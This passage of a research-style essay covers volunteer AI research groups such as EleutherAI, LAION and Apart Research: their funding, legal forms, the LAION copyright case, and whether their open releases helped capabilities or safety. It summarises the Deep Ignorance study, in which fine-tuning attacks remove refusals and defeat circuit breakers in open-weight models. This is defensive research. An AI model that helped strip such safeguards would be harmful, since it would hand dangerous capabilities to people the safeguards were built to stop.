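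Organisers could pay people in the later stages, but with a fixed budget they would have to accept fewer of them. MATS has paid stipends of $30–50 an hour. At $30 an hour, paying for the minimum 120 hours of an Apart fellowship would add $3,600 to the current cost of about $5,000 per fellow, so the money for 100 unpaid fellows would support about 58 paid ones.

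## Why do volunteer groups become nonprofits and companies, and what changes when they do?

To pay a fellow $30 an hour, a programme needs a bank account, somebody to handle the taxes, and a legal entity that can sign the contract. A volunteer group on a chat server has none of these, but it can work without them for a surprisingly long time. EleutherAI trained every model up to GPT-NeoX-20B before it became a legal entity. It could do this because Google and CoreWeave let it use their chips rather than giving it money.

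Volunteer groups often need a legal entity because of compute. A company that lends a large cluster wants to know whom to hold responsible if a volunteer misuses it. Volunteers who use MedARC's shared compute, for example, sign a contract, and someone has to be the other party. Success also creates dull work. A tool with thousands of users gets a steady stream of bug reports, and Leahy had already found that unpaid people will not reliably do boring jobs. The few people who can do the difficult jobs need an income, and other employers may offer them one after a well-known release.

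Forming a legal entity can change who gets sued, which volunteers can easily overlook until there is a lawsuit. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a registered association, for downloading one of his pictures. Without the association, he would have had to find the volunteers who ran the downloads and sue them personally.

### EleutherAI's institute

When EleutherAI announced its nonprofit institute in early 2023, over twenty of its regular contributors were already doing research full-time. According to The Decoder, the institute's funders were Stability AI, Hugging Face, the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda, former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, and the design software company Canva. The first four had a business reason to want more open models, because they released or hosted them, or sold computing power.

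The founders Connor Leahy and Sid Black stepped down as leaders at the same time, and Leahy wrote of handing control to "my trusted friends". Freeman expected informal groups to choose their leaders in roughly this way. The institute also got a board of directors that included Leahy and Colin Raffel of the University of North Carolina. A board normally has legal authority over a nonprofit's money and can dismiss its director, powers that members of a Discord server don't have. But EleutherAI didn't announce any vote for the people on its server.

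EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. It may have shrunk since 2023, when it had twenty full-time researchers, but the two figures are hard to compare. EleutherAI did not say that it paid all twenty, and other organisations may have paid some of them.

EleutherAI now publishes papers faster than it did before it became an institute. Its members wrote 28 papers in the 18 months before the announcement, or about 1.6 a month, and it now counts over 200 in total. Even if 50 of those came out before the institute, it has produced at least 150 in the under four years since, or more than three a month. Salaries probably explain some of the increase, but many of the papers have authors from several institutions, and AI researchers in general now publish more.

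As an institute, EleutherAI can also help other groups in ways it couldn't as a server. It offers them grants, compute, technical help and fiscal sponsorship, which means it holds their money and signs contracts for them. It has distributed over $1 million to community projects. The groups it features include the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer collective that traces training data, and UniverseTBD, which applies AI to astronomy.

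Fiscal sponsorship lets a new group accept a grant without hiring its own lawyers, usually in exchange for a percentage of its income. In its 2025 budget, Apart Research set aside $47,600, about 5% of the total, for the accounting, legal support and nonprofit status it got from its sponsor, Ashgro. Sponsorship also makes groups dependent on their sponsors. EleutherAI once relied on Google and CoreWeave for chips, and smaller groups now rely on EleutherAI.

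### Companies and associations

LAION chose a cheaper legal form, the registered association, which seven people can set up in Germany if they write statutes for it. Members normally elect the board, which gives them more formal power than EleutherAI's regulars have, although joining the Discord server does not make someone a member of the association. Registration does not fund salaries. The people who built LAION's datasets were unpaid, and some members had jobs at companies that profited from the data, according to *Robert Kneschke's Case Against LAION Dismissed by Hamburg Court* (2024) by CEPIC, which represents picture agencies.

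Three other groups grew out of EleutherAI. Conjecture, Leahy and Black's company, had private investors. It kept a public Discord server, mainly to let outsiders try its tools and products, and in 2022 it adopted a policy of classifying each project as secret, private or public. Louis Castricato started CarperAI, which worked on training models from people's judgments of which answers are better. CarperAI became part of Stability AI's network of labs. Tanishq Abraham started MedARC and later co-founded the medical AI company Sophont.

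Nous Research began as a loose group of volunteers who trained open-weight models further and shared the results. It became a company, and in 2025 raised $50 million in a round led by Paradigm, a firm known for investing in cryptocurrency. That is about 52 times what Apart Research was then trying to raise for a year's work. But Paradigm expects its stake to become worth much more than it paid, so the researchers will eventually need something to sell.

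| Group | Form | Main support | Role of volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Nonprofit since 2023 | Donations and grants | Do research alongside staff |
| LAION | Registered association | Donated compute, members' outside jobs | Built the datasets |
| Conjecture | Company | Investors | Tried its tools |
| CarperAI | Lab backed by a company | Stability AI | Outnumbered its full-time staff in 2022 |
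| MedARC | Volunteer group backed by a company | Sophont | Do most of the research, with a chance of a job |
| Nous Research | Company | Venture capital | Started the group and contribute to open projects |

### What happens when one sponsor stops paying

Stability AI supported most of these groups at some point. It provided the compute for Pythia, sponsored LAION-5B, donated to EleutherAI's institute, and backed CarperAI and MedARC. In 2022, much of this seemingly independent movement relied on one young company. Stability AI later ran into financial trouble, and its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024.

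MedARC slowed down after Stability AI paused its compute, which shows that losing a sponsor can hurt even a group that pays no salaries. Scotti points out that volunteers lose more than processor time in such cases, because a shared cluster also gives everyone the same data and software and lets people without a powerful GPU run experiments.

Sophont has replaced Stability AI as MedARC's source of compute. It is less likely to lose interest than Stability AI was, because Abraham and Scotti work at both Sophont and MedARC, but if Sophont fails, MedARC will lose its compute again. Scotti has suggested that MedARC could become an established nonprofit and organise dozens of projects for funders that lack the time to support them properly. MedARC would then have more sources of money, but it would also have to pay staff.

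### The funding crises at Apart Research and AI Safety Camp

By 2025 Apart Research had salaried staff, though its hackathon participants and fellows were mostly unpaid. Its money was due to run out in June, and it appealed for $954,800 to cover a year, 73% of it for the equivalent of eight full-time staff. That budget was about 40% more than the roughly $680,000 it had raised in the previous 12 months. It needed at least $238,700 to keep research and events going for three months.

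A past donor asked on the EA Forum why Apart suddenly needed money, noting that its appeal on the donation site Manifund had raised only $346 so far. The reply in *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* explains that many sponsors paid for particular events and projects, but Apart depended mostly on three funders for its general costs: Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Long-Term Future Fund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Apart had been confident that the Long-Term Future Fund would support it again. The person who handled the application there rated it second-highest among their grants, but the fund was short of money and couldn't afford a grant that large. Apart also regretted planning its growth on the assumption that its funding would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024.

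Apart Research survived with fewer staff. By November 2025, it had about four full-time staff and had run five more hackathons, including one with over 1,000 participants. The later stages of its programme may have suffered more than the hackathons. Between the spring appeal and November, its reported total of participants rose from 3,500 to 5,000, while its totals for fellows and peer-reviewed papers stayed at 105 and 22. Some of these totals were probably out of date, since Apart also reported new papers in that period. But the pattern would make sense, because an extra hackathon participant adds very little work, while a fellow needs months of a research manager's time.

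AI Safety Camp's crisis began with grants it had already received from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The people who wind up a bankrupt company can sometimes demand the return of gifts it made before the bankruptcy, which is called a clawback. AI Safety Camp therefore froze $255,000, including a year's salary for three staff, and its operations coordinator had to leave. It still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but only for participants' stipends, so the two remaining organisers ran the ninth camp as volunteers.

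AI Safety Camp's organizers warned that they had no savings left to do this again and would not run a tenth camp without funding. A private donor gave €5,000, and five others offered $7,000 through Manifund. But the camp would get none of that $7,000 unless people pledged another $21,000.

The camp found enough money for its tenth edition in early 2025, but its finances were still uncertain a year later. In late January 2026, Remmelt Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* was seeking at least $20,000 and preferably $90,000, and had raised nothing on Manifund with 41 days to go. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to match donations, so reaching the minimum would bring in $40,000, less than a third of the $126,000 the camp had budgeted for that edition's basic costs.

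A group with several donors is less likely to lose all its funding at once, but it still has to fundraise constantly. Suppose each donor has a 20% chance of stopping in any year, independently of the others, so a group with one donor has a 20% chance of losing all its income. With four equal donors, the chance of losing all of them is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, but the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A volunteer group can usually cope with losing a quarter of its income, but a group that pays eight salaries may have to dismiss two people.

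Donors in AI safety are also not independent of one another. FTX's collapse affected many organisations at once, and Apart and the camp both relied on the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund is now closing because its managers decided to step back, according to a notice on the EA Forum. EA Funds, which ran it, has launched a new fund for similar work.

### Kneschke v. LAION and the research exception

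A nonprofit can have legal rights that a company lacks. In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a preview of Kneschke's photograph from a stock agency's website, used software to check whether the picture matched its caption, and kept only the link and description. The agency's terms of use already banned bots. Kneschke sued to stop the copying. A Hamburg court dismissed the case in September 2024, and the Hamburg appeal court upheld the dismissal on 10 December 2025.

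The appeal court found that LAION had copied the photograph without permission, but that two exceptions in German copyright law each allowed it. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of a court press release, sets out the rules. Both concern text and data mining, which means analysing works automatically to get information from them:

- Section 44b lets anyone copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access, unless the copyright holder has opted out in a machine-readable form.
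- Section 60d lets research organisations with non-commercial purposes copy works for scientific research, and copyright holders cannot opt out.

LAION's status mattered only for Section 60d. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the appeal court accepted that LAION was non-commercial because its statutes made it a non-profit and it gave its results away. Companies also used the dataset, but Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) reports that the court did not count this against LAION because those companies had no decisive influence over the association. The lower court had similarly refused to treat members' paid work for such companies as the association's own activity.

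The research exception didn't change the result, because the court also found that Kneschke had not shown that the agency's ban, written in ordinary English, was machine-readable in 2021. The exception could matter much more for a new dataset. Many websites now block AI companies' bots with robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages to avoid, and today's language models can easily read a ban in plain English. A company relying on Section 44b would probably have to leave out pictures covered by these bans, while a non-profit research group could still use them.

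A group does not need to register to benefit from the research exception. German law extends it to individual researchers with non-commercial purposes, so LAION's volunteers might have qualified without forming an association, but they would then have been the defendants themselves. It is also easier to prove a non-commercial purpose with an association's statutes than with old Discord messages.

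The protection, however, covers only the copying needed to make the dataset. The appeal court did not decide whether developers may train models on it. The protection also does not cover LAION-5B's links to abuse images, which raise questions of criminal law rather than copyright.

LAION's victory is also not final. Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download counted as copying, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption was not data mining, because mining requires large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining, since it produces information about whether the picture and caption match.

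The German rules implement an EU directive, so Koch said the court would have to refer any unresolved questions about the directive to the EU's top court in Luxembourg. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, expected a referral that would include questions about the research exception. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the German court's decision. If the court refers the case, a final ruling could easily take another year or more.

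Another case may make non-profit status less valuable. A Hungarian publisher has sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general at the EU's Court of Justice, gave an opinion on 3 November 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar thinks the EU's general exception, which Section 44b puts into German law, usually covers AI training. The judges don't have to follow his opinion, but they often follow such advice. If they follow it here, companies and nonprofits will have similar rights to use material whose owners have not opted out, and the research exception will mainly matter for material whose owners have opted out.

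### What incorporation costs

When EleutherAI became a nonprofit, it promised to keep running like an open-door research institute, where anyone could listen in on meetings and join in. It has largely kept that promise, although it now asks learners to mostly watch. Staff and volunteers still talk in the same channels, but staff can work on a project full time and know which grants the institute has applied for. Volunteers who follow the discussion in their spare time may be able to improve the plan, but they will seldom be there when someone decides what to fund.

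Early EleutherAI members could also pursue whatever interested them. They could use idle GPUs to make pictures with VQGAN-CLIP without having to justify it to a donor. Unpaid people at EleutherAI still have much of this freedom, as the summer programme's papers on piano music and astronomy show. Paid staff have less of it, because a donor who funds interpretability research, for example, can reasonably expect the money to be spent on that.

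AI Safety Camp has faced this problem openly, since it hosts both technical research and campaigns to slow down AI development. One commenter on its funding appeal for the eleventh camp suggested letting donors fund only one kind of project. AI Safety Camp was reluctant because its organisers spend more than half their time on communications and logistics that support every project, and dividing the stipends by topic would create more paperwork.

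Whether these losses are worth it depends on the work. A library like TransformerLens needs somebody to fix it even when no volunteer wants to, and a long training run needs people who can respond immediately when it crashes. Salaries help a great deal with both. A group that mainly discusses ideas and runs small experiments gains much less from salaries and still has to fund them every month. It can use a fiscal sponsor to hold the occasional grant and wait to hire anyone until it has a job that volunteers have repeatedly failed to do.

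## Do volunteer open-model groups advance AI capabilities more than safety?

EleutherAI and LAION gave their models, data and code to everyone, including companies that were building more capable AI. Some people who work on AI safety think this did more harm than good. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI developers used the models, data and methods that these groups released.
2. AI advanced faster as a result.
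3. The faster progress did more damage than the resulting safety research could make up for.

The main worry is that safety researchers will have less time to prepare if dangerous AI arrives sooner. Misuse is a separate concern, because a scammer can misuse even a model that is far behind the best ones, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

### Who used the releases?

Large companies used these groups' data. Meta trained models on parts of the Pile, as did Microsoft and Nvidia for Megatron-Turing NLG. Meta also trained its first LLaMA models on Books3, which is part of the Pile. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on LAION-5B, and Google used LAION-400M for the first version of Imagen.

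Companies also built on the models. In 2023, Meta researchers taught GPT-J to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. The data company Databricks turned GPT-J into a chatbot called Dolly. A month later, it rebuilt Dolly on Pythia, although EleutherAI had designed Pythia for studying how models learn.

Companies used methods that EleutherAI developed or promoted in the strongest models. Chinese researchers invented rotary embeddings, a way of representing each word's position in a text, and EleutherAI's members tested and promoted them. Meta adopted them for LLaMA and credited EleutherAI. Each layer of a language model normally does one calculation that draws on other positions in the text, and then a second on each position separately. EleutherAI's GPT-J does both at once. Google copied this design in PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model of 2022, and reported that it made training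 large models about 15% faster.

### How much sooner did AI advance?

One way to estimate the effect is to consider how long people would have waited for a similar public release without these groups. The main candidates for that release are Meta's OPT, BigScience's BLOOM and Meta's LLaMA.

| EleutherAI release | Date | Months before OPT (May 2022) | Months before BLOOM (July 2022) | Months before LLaMA (February 2023) |
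|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | January 2021 | 16 | 18 | 25 |
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 14 | 16 | 23 |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 11 | 13 | 20 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 3 | 5 | 12 |

OPT is the best comparison for the models because it came first and in many sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Compared with OPT's release, the public got a model like GPT-J about 11 months earlier than it otherwise would have, and one like GPT-NeoX-20B three months earlier. GPT-J's lead was probably closer to six months, because Meta had released English models with up to 13 billion parameters around the end of 2021.

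These estimates assume the other releases would have come out on the same dates without EleutherAI. That may be wrong, since EleutherAI says its members helped start or contributed to BLOOM and Stable Diffusion.

RedPajama, a public dataset modelled on LLaMA's training text, came out 27 months after EleutherAI's text dataset, the Pile. But EleutherAI's volunteers had built the Pile in about half a year of spare time, so a paid team at Meta or Microsoft could probably have made something similar in weeks. The Korean company Kakao Brain released about 750 million image-text pairs a year after LAION-400M came out. DataComp's 12.8 billion pairs followed LAION-5B by 13 months, with help from LAION members.

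These are gains for people who had no access to such models or data. The leading developers already had better models of their own. GPT-J roughly matched a small version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had described a year earlier. In April and May 2021, before GPT-J was released, Huawei and the South Korean company Naver announced models about as large as the biggest version of GPT-3.

EleutherAI most plausibly sped up the leading developers through its methods. If bigger computers and better methods together multiply the effective compute behind the best models by ten each year, a 15% gain equals about 22 days of progress, because 10 to the power of 0.06 is 1.15, and 0.06 of a year is 22 days. That estimate is probably too high for GPT-J's trick of running two calculations at once. Not every developer adopted it (LLaMA doesn't use it), and the head start lasts only until somebody else would have had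 the same idea. The idea is not very surprising, so Google's engineers might well have found it themselves within a year or two.

LAION's effect on image generators was probably larger, because volunteers supplied most of the data for the best-known open image generator. But image generators matter much less than language models to concerns about dangerous AI.

### EleutherAI's case for release

EleutherAI made its case in 2021, in EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*. It gave three arguments:

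- Some important safety research needs direct access to a large model, and some abilities appear only in large models. GPT-3 had not caused a catastrophe, so researchers could study models of that size before more dangerous ones existed.
- More than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI published its paper, which showed that a simple method worked if a developer spent enough money. Rich organisations could copy it, and the most dangerous 1% of users would do almost all the harm.
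- Language models are only one of many tools for spreading falsehoods. Restricting them would not protect society, which needs to study such attacks and develop defences.

The first two arguments, that release makes a big difference and that it makes little, can both be true if the people who gain access are mostly researchers with little money and the dangerous people are mostly rich. Governments and large companies plausibly fit that description of dangerous people, but a fraudster or a lone extremist is less likely to, and either could download a large model that they couldn't afford to train.

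EleutherAI also argued that if random volunteers could build such a model in their free time, almost anyone could. This claim was too strong, because the volunteers depended on chips from Google and CoreWeave and still never built a model as large as GPT-3.

EleutherAI said in the post that it would not release a truly unprecedented model, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Its policy was therefore to release models behind the frontier, and it kept to that policy.

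Some people at EleutherAI saw some benefit in speeding up AI. In a statement to a US Senate forum, Biderman said that the group's founders thought keeping GPT-3 closed had stifled innovation and research on the technology's limitations and biases. A critic could fairly reply that some of this innovation was the capabilities progress that worries safety researchers.

### Did Connor Leahy change his mind?

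EleutherAI co-founder Connor Leahy was an early defender of releasing models. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, he called cheap GPT-3-like models part of an inevitable trend that EleutherAI could not meaningfully derail. He thought the group's biggest influence would be to give academics and other people with few resources access to these models.

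In 2022 Leahy co-founded Conjecture, which kept its research private by default. Critics accused him of jumping from one extreme to the other without much new evidence. Leahy replied that EleutherAI had never favoured releasing everything, which is consistent with the 2021 post. He also said in 2022 that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake, although he didn't think it was.

His later warnings are much harsher. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, after GPT-4 came out, he complained that people were putting powerful open-source systems on hobbyists' computers worldwide, so there would be "no shut-off button". In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By 2026 he was at ControlAI, and Modern CTO Podcast's *Episode 960* introduces its interview with him partly as a discussion of why banning superintelligence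 outright might be safest.

He seems to have changed his mind mostly about how close the danger is. Someone can consistently think that releasing a model with 6 billion parameters was safe in 2021 and that releasing a much stronger one now would be reckless. But the inevitability argument is hard to reconcile with a campaign for a ban. If nobody could stop GPT-3-like models from spreading, supporters of a ban need to explain why governments could stop stronger ones. They could reply that frontier training now takes enormous data centres, which governments can find.

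Other critics reject open weights for very powerful AI in general. According to downes.ca, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in 2023 that publishing such systems would be a bad idea and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years. People still disagree, and OpenAI itself released open-weight models in 2025, but those releases don't refute his argument, which was about unbelievably potent AI. Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI* is more conditional. It discusses when the harms of releasing a model would outweigh the benefits, and whether anyone could see that point coming in time.

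Some people think the groups were too small to matter. This is convincing for their models, which were always well behind the best private ones, but less so for their methods and data, because an idea tested on a small model can work just as well in a large one.

### What did safety research gain?

EleutherAI's models have more than 100 million downloads, but this is weak evidence of their effect on safety. People can download a model to build a product or to run an experiment, and an automated test may download the same model hundreds of times.

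In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and GPT-J to measure how much text language models memorise, and found that GPT-J could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile, its training dataset. They needed models of several sizes and their exact training text. Few developers had published both, so the study might not have happened in the same form without EleutherAI.

Other studies depended less on EleutherAI. David Bau's laboratory used GPT-J to find where a model stores a fact and then change that fact, but also tested the method on a version of GPT-2. Collin Burns and colleagues searched six models, including GPT-J, for internal signs of whether a model treats a statement as true. The sparse autoencoder paper by Cunningham and others used Pythia, but GPT-2 would probably have worked too, since Joseph Bloom trained similar autoencoders on it a few months later.

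This small, unsystematic sample suggests that EleutherAI's models were essential for research on training and memorisation, and convenient for much of the rest. They have also become less important, since many interpretability researchers now use models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

EleutherAI also brought people into AI safety. Leahy, one of its founders, said in 2022 that five core members had changed jobs because of the group, and that four of them went into alignment. The count is his own and covers very few people.

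A rough calculation can show how large these gains would have to be. Suppose the releases gave 100 safety researchers the equivalent of six extra months of useful work each, or 50 years in total. Suppose also that 1,000 people will be working on safety when dangerous AI arrives. If it arrived one working day sooner, they would lose 1,000 days of research between them, or four years at 250 working days a year. The releases would therefore break even if they brought dangerous AI forward by 12.5 working days, or two and a half weeks.

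The 22-day estimate for GPT-J's trick is slightly more than that, so it matters whether others would have found the trick anyway. It seems more likely than not that they would have found it well before dangerous AI arrives. In that case, its lasting effect on the arrival date is close to zero, and even modest gains for safety outweigh it. But all of the inputs are guesses, and a day of research just before dangerous AI arrives may be worth several earlier ones, because researchers will have much more relevant models to study. The charge that EleutherAI did more for capabilities than for safety is therefore unproven and probably wrong, but this conclusion is uncertain.

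### Deep Ignorance

EleutherAI's more recent safety work deals with the misuse of open-weight models. A company that keeps its model private can filter requests and train the model to refuse some of them. But anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on chosen text). In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tested removing dangerous biology from the training text so that the model would never learn it.

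The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, using the same design as one of the Pythia models. The models differed only in how the team had filtered the training text, so any difference in their knowledge should come from the filter.

The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched each document for about 6,000 terms common in papers on risky biology. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms, and the team kept them without further checks. The team then used a small language model to choose which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training a model. In a stricter version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training.

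To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore set aside questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models did little better than random guessing. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense, although the stricter filter lowered general knowledge scores slightly.

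The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biology papers over 10,000 steps. The models improved but still knew less than the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, the alternative safeguard, trains a finished model so that its internal processing breaks down when it deals with a dangerous topic. It failed after a little fine-tuning, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia did not make them better at risky biology.

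The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. A determined attacker could afford much more. In a blog post about its paper *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI says it does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, but hopes filtering will be enough against people who have little data.

Filtering has other limits:

- The filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt included a passage with the answer, as it might if the model could search the web.
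- Circuit breaking helped with that problem, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and helpful passages together.
- Training the models on false biology as well did not reliably improve on filtering alone.
- The test measures factual knowledge, not whether a model could help someone make a weapon.
- Filtering seems to work less well against toxic language than against specialised knowledge.

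Even so, this is good evidence for a safeguard that suits open-weight models. Earlier researchers had tried a related idea only on models with up to 500 million parameters, using up to 500 steps of fine-tuning. EleutherAI suggests that AI companies had the compute for such a study but kept their training data secret, partly to avoid helping competitors and partly because they feared copyright lawsuits. EleutherAI already published its training data and had learned how to train models by building them, so its early capabilities work helped make this safety research possible.

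The project was not mainly volunteer work, however. Three of the ten authors were from EleutherAI, and the other seven were from the UK AI Security Institute. CoreWeave donated the chips used to develop the filters, and the attacks were run on a British public computing cluster.

AE Studio, a technology company, has continued this line of work with Anthropic researchers, and in August 2026 it announced a method called GRAM. AE Studio says that the released model behaved as if it had never learned the dangerous information, even after simulated attackers tried to train it back in. This claim comes from a press release, so it deserves more caution than the detailed results in *Deep Ignorance*. EleutherAI also runs the Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit.

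### Public discussion of dangerous findings

Since EleutherAI can't vet its public chat, Phang and colleagues rely on members to be careful with dual-use information, which has both harmless and harmful uses. Leahy said in 2022 that EleutherAI had been the first to find at least two ways to make models more capable, and had kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. EleutherAI later published the idea, and Google researchers popularized it in January 2022. If this account is right, a volunteer group can keep a secret for a while. But secrecy makes little lasting difference if somebody else soon has the same idea, and the charge against open releases has the same weakness.

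Leahy also said Conjecture had security that a volunteer-driven community could not have. A company can choose whom it hires and restrict who sees a result. On a public server, a newcomer may be the first to notice something dangerous and post it before anyone can object.

*Deep Ignorance* found that a model that has never learned a dangerous method can still use it if someone pastes a description into the prompt. This makes a searchable chat log a little more worrying, because people could find such descriptions there. For biology, the risk from EleutherAI's server is probably small, since its members mostly discuss machine learning and scientific papers contain far more detail. People must register before they can download WMDP's collection of risky biology papers. EleutherAI could adopt a similar compromise by keeping a private channel for the few findings that members think might be dangerous,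 though outsiders would then have to trust the people who decide what goes there.

### Open-weight models in 2026

The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies and are only months behind the best closed models. MINT's *Model Capabilities and Open-Model Markets* (2026) cites a Mozilla finding that open-weight models handle most of the text that passes through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Little of this would change if EleutherAI stopped releasing models.

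However, the possible harm from misuse has grown. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that other companies' models had probably reached that level or soon would, and considers whether releasing the weights of models that capable would be bad. EleutherAI's 2021 argument that GPT-3 had proved harmless enough does not apply to these models, because it was about much weaker ones.

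Researchers do not yet have a reliable way to make open-weight releases safe. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) treat this as an unsolved technical problem in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Their co-authors include people from FAR.AI, Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute.

EleutherAI can now do more about open-weight risks by developing safeguards that larger companies adopt than by deciding whether to release its own models. One such safeguard, filtering training data, is cheap. But a developer that wants to sell its model to biologists has a reason to keep biology texts in the data, and EleutherAI cannot make it remove them.

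## What can volunteers do that funded teams cannot, and the reverse?

Volunteer groups are usually better than funded teams at finding unusual expertise, choosing their own topics, and starting quickly. Funded teams usually have more compute, better access to unreleased models, and more time to concentrate. *Deep Ignorance* combined a volunteer group's experience, government researchers, and donated chips, which few safety projects can do.

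### Breadth, freedom and speed

A good recent example of breadth comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left thousands of problems in more than 1,000 papers. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website, and in August 2025 he added a comments section. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company, posted progress on one of them. Another commenter, the mathematician Terence Tao, thought he had found a flaw, but van Doorn convinced him that the argument worked. A university would have had no obvious reason to look for van Doorn, who had almost completed a master's degree ten years earlier, but he could post on Bloom's site without being recruited.

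Volunteers can also publish their failures and methods without asking an employer. Companies are often more selective. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI provided its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for ten of them, and neither for the rest. On Bloom's site, people can also read the failed attempts. Volunteers' freedom to publish probably matters more in safety research, where a result may embarrass the company whose model it concerns.

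Volunteers can start right away, while a funded team would probably have to write a grant application first. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who were in their early twenties and had met on a Discord server about AI, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. On Christmas morning Barreto announced a solution, but a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977. By 4 January the pair had solved a different problem, and this time nobody found an earlier proof.

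### How large is the resource gap?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $48,000 over 20 working days. The median was $14 a day in late March, according to the investor Tunguz, and above $600 by mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). By then, the top tenth of researchers were using more than $7,000 a day.

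Volunteers have much less to spend:

- The $400 of compute that each Apart hackathon team gets would last the median OpenAI researcher 80 minutes of an eight-hour day.
- Two gold sponsors of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, each give the project $1,000 a month, as Stenberg, its lead developer, wrote in June 2026. That would last the researcher less than half a day.
- The $1 million or so that EleutherAI has given to community projects would cover one median OpenAI researcher for about 417 working days.

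Non-monetary help, such as MedARC's shared cluster, can be worth more than any of the sums above. Anthropic has also offered open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

List prices overstate what OpenAI spends, since it presumably runs its own models for less than it charges customers, but they are a fair measure of what a volunteer would pay for the same help. The $2,400 also seems to cover only running finished models, so the chips for training experiments would cost extra. But a researcher who uses 170 times as much AI as in March is surely not 170 times as productive.

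Falling AI prices help volunteers. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continues, work that costs $48,000 today will cost about $3,700 in a year, and a $400 hackathon grant will pay for it in about 22 months. The estimate comes from benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, so it may not hold for research. AI companies will also have moved on to better models by then, which hurts volunteers who want to study the newest models but matters much less to those who want to repeat a published experiment.

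### Unreleased models and sustained attention

Volunteers can't buy access to unreleased models. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. Outsiders could read those proofs, but to find out whether an unreleased model deceives its developers, they must run it or rely on someone who has. A company can arrange early access for an outside organisation under contract, but it can hardly do so for a public Discord server. Volunteers therefore mostly test a model after its developer has decided to release it.

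Funded teams can also pay people to keep working on a difficult problem. Most volunteers fit research around a job, and some gradually stop contributing. Van Doorn took six months off work in 2024 to concentrate on mathematics, but few people can afford to do that.

A volunteer project can still outlast almost any grant if a few people stay. curl has existed for nearly 30 years, and although its maintainers sell support contracts, much of the work is voluntary. Of the 85 people who contributed to version 8.22.0, 55 were new. Because most contributors change from one release to the next, the project depends on its maintainers to remember why the code is written as it is.

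### More work from one volunteer, and more to review

AI lets one volunteer do work that used to need several people. Bloom had ChatGPT write the code for his website. Price, who did not finish college, asks a chatbot for a proof, has a fresh copy check it, and repeats this until the proof seems to hold. He and Barreto are now co-authors with Tao and other mathematicians on a paper that solves one of the more significant Erdős problems. But Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the proofs himself. Barreto helps him find mathematicians who will, and their time is as scarce as before.

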